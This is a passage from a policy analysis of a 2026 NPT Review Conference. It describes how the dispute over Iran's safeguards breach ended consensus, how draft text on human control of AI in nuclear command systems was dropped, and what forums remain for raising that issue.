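The second revision was already shorter. Paragraph 7 expressed concern about breaches of safeguards in general. Paragraph 8, on Iran, supported a diplomatic solution and stressed the need for cooperation on undeclared nuclear material. When the plenary reached these paragraphs on 18 May, the United States wanted "much stronger language". Britain proposed a sentence recalling the board's finding, arguing that the treaty's credibility would suffer if parties could not even state it. Australia, Argentina, the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates supported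 Britain, and Germany ruled out deleting the paragraphs. Canada wanted a stronger text but called the draft a good-faith effort, close to the minimum it could accept.

Iran rejected "any even indirect reference" to its programme and wanted both paragraphs removed. It said the board's decision was political and legally flawed, and that any account of the facts should begin by condemning the attacks. Russia agreed that paragraph 8 should be removed, arguing that no earlier outcome document had mentioned Iran's programme and that the board had adopted its decision with only 19 of 35 votes. It wanted the conference to express grave concern about the Israeli and American attacks instead. China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal from the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's programme, and on the attacks that followed. South Africa, with support from Brazil, proposed adding a paragraph noting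 concern about the legality of the attacks.

These positions left very little room for compromise. If the text recalled the board's finding, Iran would block it, and if it left Iran out, several Western governments would see the conference as ignoring a serious breach of the treaty. In the third revision, Viet dropped the references to a diplomatic solution and undeclared material, and wrote instead that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". The treaty already forbids this to every non-nuclear-weapon state, so the sentence added no obligation, but it still singled out Iran. In the fourth revision, the sentence was in square brackets, the usual sign that text has not been agreed.

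The United States said on the closing day that it had been ready to accept the fourth revision and that Iran had held the other parties "hostage". Iran replied that two countries with nuclear weapons had attacked it and were now misusing the conference. Russia regretted that Viet had not put the draft to the conference for adoption. According to the United Nations, divisions over Iran ended the last-minute efforts to reach consensus. In the UN account of the closing statements, no state cites AI as a reason for refusing the document.

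The removal of the human-control text and the failure of the conference were separate events. The text had been out of the draft for two days when the conference failed, so if the parties had settled the dispute over Iran, they would have adopted a document without it. Keeping it would not have saved the conference. The two events may still be indirectly connected, since the long arguments about Iran, safeguards and nuclear sharing took up time that delegations could have spent on human control, and made a drastic cut in the text more attractive.

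The failure also deprived the Stockholm Initiative of a new way to question the nuclear-weapon states. The third revision would have given each of the five its own session at future Review Conferences to answer questions on its national report, with UNODA collecting questions in advance. Other governments could have asked, for example, which actions Britain regards as "critical" to a nuclear decision, or what steps China takes to keep people in control. France, the United Kingdom and the United States had told the disarmament committee that they supported an interactive discussion of this kind once per review cycle. On the last day the United States tried to save the section on strengthening the review process, which dealt with such matters, by proposing to adopt it as a separate decision. Japan agreed, but Russia rejected the proposal and China did not want to select one part of the package.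 Viet concluded that there was no consensus.

### After May 2026

The five nuclear-weapon states can still discuss human control in the P5 process. Britain, France and the United States are to chair it in turn, and promised the conference that they would seek "new momentum". All three have already accepted human control, and chairing the process gives them a good opportunity to raise it with China and Russia. However, the measures they named in New York were a system for announcing missile and space launches, and ways to build confidence about nuclear tests. Launch notices would help officers to recognise a harmless rocket on a warning screen, but neither measure would limit what AI does in a command system.

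Campaigners also continued to raise the subject outside the treaty's meetings. On 14 July the director of the Arms Control Association, a research and advocacy group in Washington, addressed an assembly of Nobel laureates on AI and nuclear war at Castel Gandolfo in Italy. The speech's title, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), repeats the demand for human control that had disappeared from the drafts in New York.

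The next Review Conference will be in 2031. The Netherlands, speaking for 31 states, including eight members of the Stockholm Initiative, had proposed 2030. Under the timetable Viet presented for 2031, the first preparatory session will take place in Vienna in July 2028. Until then, the Initiative has no regular NPT meeting at which to ask for human control again.
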